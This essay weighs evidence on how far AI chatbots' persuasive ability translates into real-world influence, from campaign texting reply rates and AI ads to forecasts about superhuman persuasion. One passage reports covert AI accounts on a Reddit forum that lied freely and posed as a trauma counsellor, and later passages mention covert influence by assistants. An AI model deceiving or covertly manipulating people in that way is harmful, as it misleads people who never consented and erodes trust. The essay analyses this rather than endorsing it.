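In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers at persuasion, but in autumn 2026 several writers noted how little effect this ability seemed to have in ordinary life. Simon (2026) argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, published in September, that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought in October, Linch (2026) put AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. Linch gave more weight to the lack of real-world effects than to the experiments.

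In November, Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) made the most detailed case. Its best evidence comes from the US midterm elections, in which a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). In one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and only 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

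A chatbot can be extremely persuasive in laboratory conversations and still have no visible effect on an election, because few of the voters it targets reply and even fewer stay for long. If everyone who replied moved by 21 points, as people did in the open conversation about basic income, the average shift across all targeted voters would be 0.017 × 21, or about 0.36 points. If only those who stayed for an hour moved that much, the average would be between 0.04 and 0.07 points.

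Tadepalli's other evidence is less convincing. Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated ads, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But an AI-generated video is different from a persuasive conversation, and polls can be wrong for many reasons, so a four-point error could easily hide a one-point effect. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns, in which none of the five operations gained a real audience. However, the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and a successful one might be harder to catch.

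The best counterexample is an experiment that Linch describes, in which researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum. The accounts changed people's minds more often than 98% of the forum's users did. They also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. So AI can persuade people who never signed up for a study. But people post on that forum to have their opinions challenged, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. The result therefore fits Simon's argument and the worry about persuasive AI equally well.

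Campaigns can buy attention. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But the same research found that traditional methods currently scale better. People also rarely ask chatbots for political advice. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom to vote for.

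This debate is mostly about reach, and the chatbots in it mostly used familiar methods, so it leaves open whether machines could find new ways to get attention. Opening an email is a small decision that people make many times a day, and Meta's system got people to do it more often. But attention is so scarce that even a large improvement may not matter much. If a campaign's reply rate rose by 45%, from 1.7% to about 2.5%, the average shift in the example would rise only from 0.36 to 0.52 points.

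Linch is more worried about the future than the present. In a follow-up, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch notes that people in persuasion-heavy jobs have adopted AI at an ordinary rate, much more slowly than software engineers, but expects that AI could soon surpass the best human persuaders. An AI with Bill Clinton's political skills and time for everyone could have enormous influence using techniques that are thousands of years old, without exploiting a hidden flaw in human thinking.

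### Which decisions look most exposed?

An influencer can search for techniques most easily when people make a decision often and the result comes back quickly.

| Decision | How often people make it | When the influencer learns the result | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a message or clicking an ad | many times a day | within hours | gains of 7% to 47% |
| Choosing a product with a chatbot's help | often | at once | 61% chose sponsored books, against 22% with search |
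| Voting on a policy | every few years | never, for any one person | about 1 point after eight weeks of covert persuasion |

Games, gambling apps and subscriptions are among the areas where the discovery of new techniques could go furthest, because the same customer makes hundreds of choices and the company records them all. Decisions such as choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment are rarer and harder to learn from. But they often begin with small steps, such as clicking a link or asking an assistant which option to look at first, and a company can test those steps as easily as it tests an ad. In Anthropic's trial with analysts, a few choices about method largely predicted the final recommendation.

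On present evidence, more gains of the size Meta reports seem likely for clicks and similar choices, mostly from better versions of known methods. A new technique that greatly changes most people's important decisions seems unlikely in the next few years. Several results should raise that estimate:

- A model trained on people's reactions beats the best known method on new people, with messages of the same length and at the same speed.
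- An assistant trained on its users' reactions has a covert effect that grows over several months.
- Platforms find gains in purchases as large as those in opens and clicks, and the gains are still there when they test the same messages on the same audience months later.
- People in sales, fundraising and politics start to rely on AI as heavily as software engineers do.

The estimate should fall if larger searches keep producing messages that experienced copywriters recognise, or if bigger models stop being more persuasive. Bocconi University has reported research suggesting that single political messages may already be close to a ceiling on persuasiveness, though conversations may not be. Testing one technique repeatedly on the same people would be especially informative. If its effect halved each time they met it, an influencer would need a constant supply of new techniques to keep the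 same influence.
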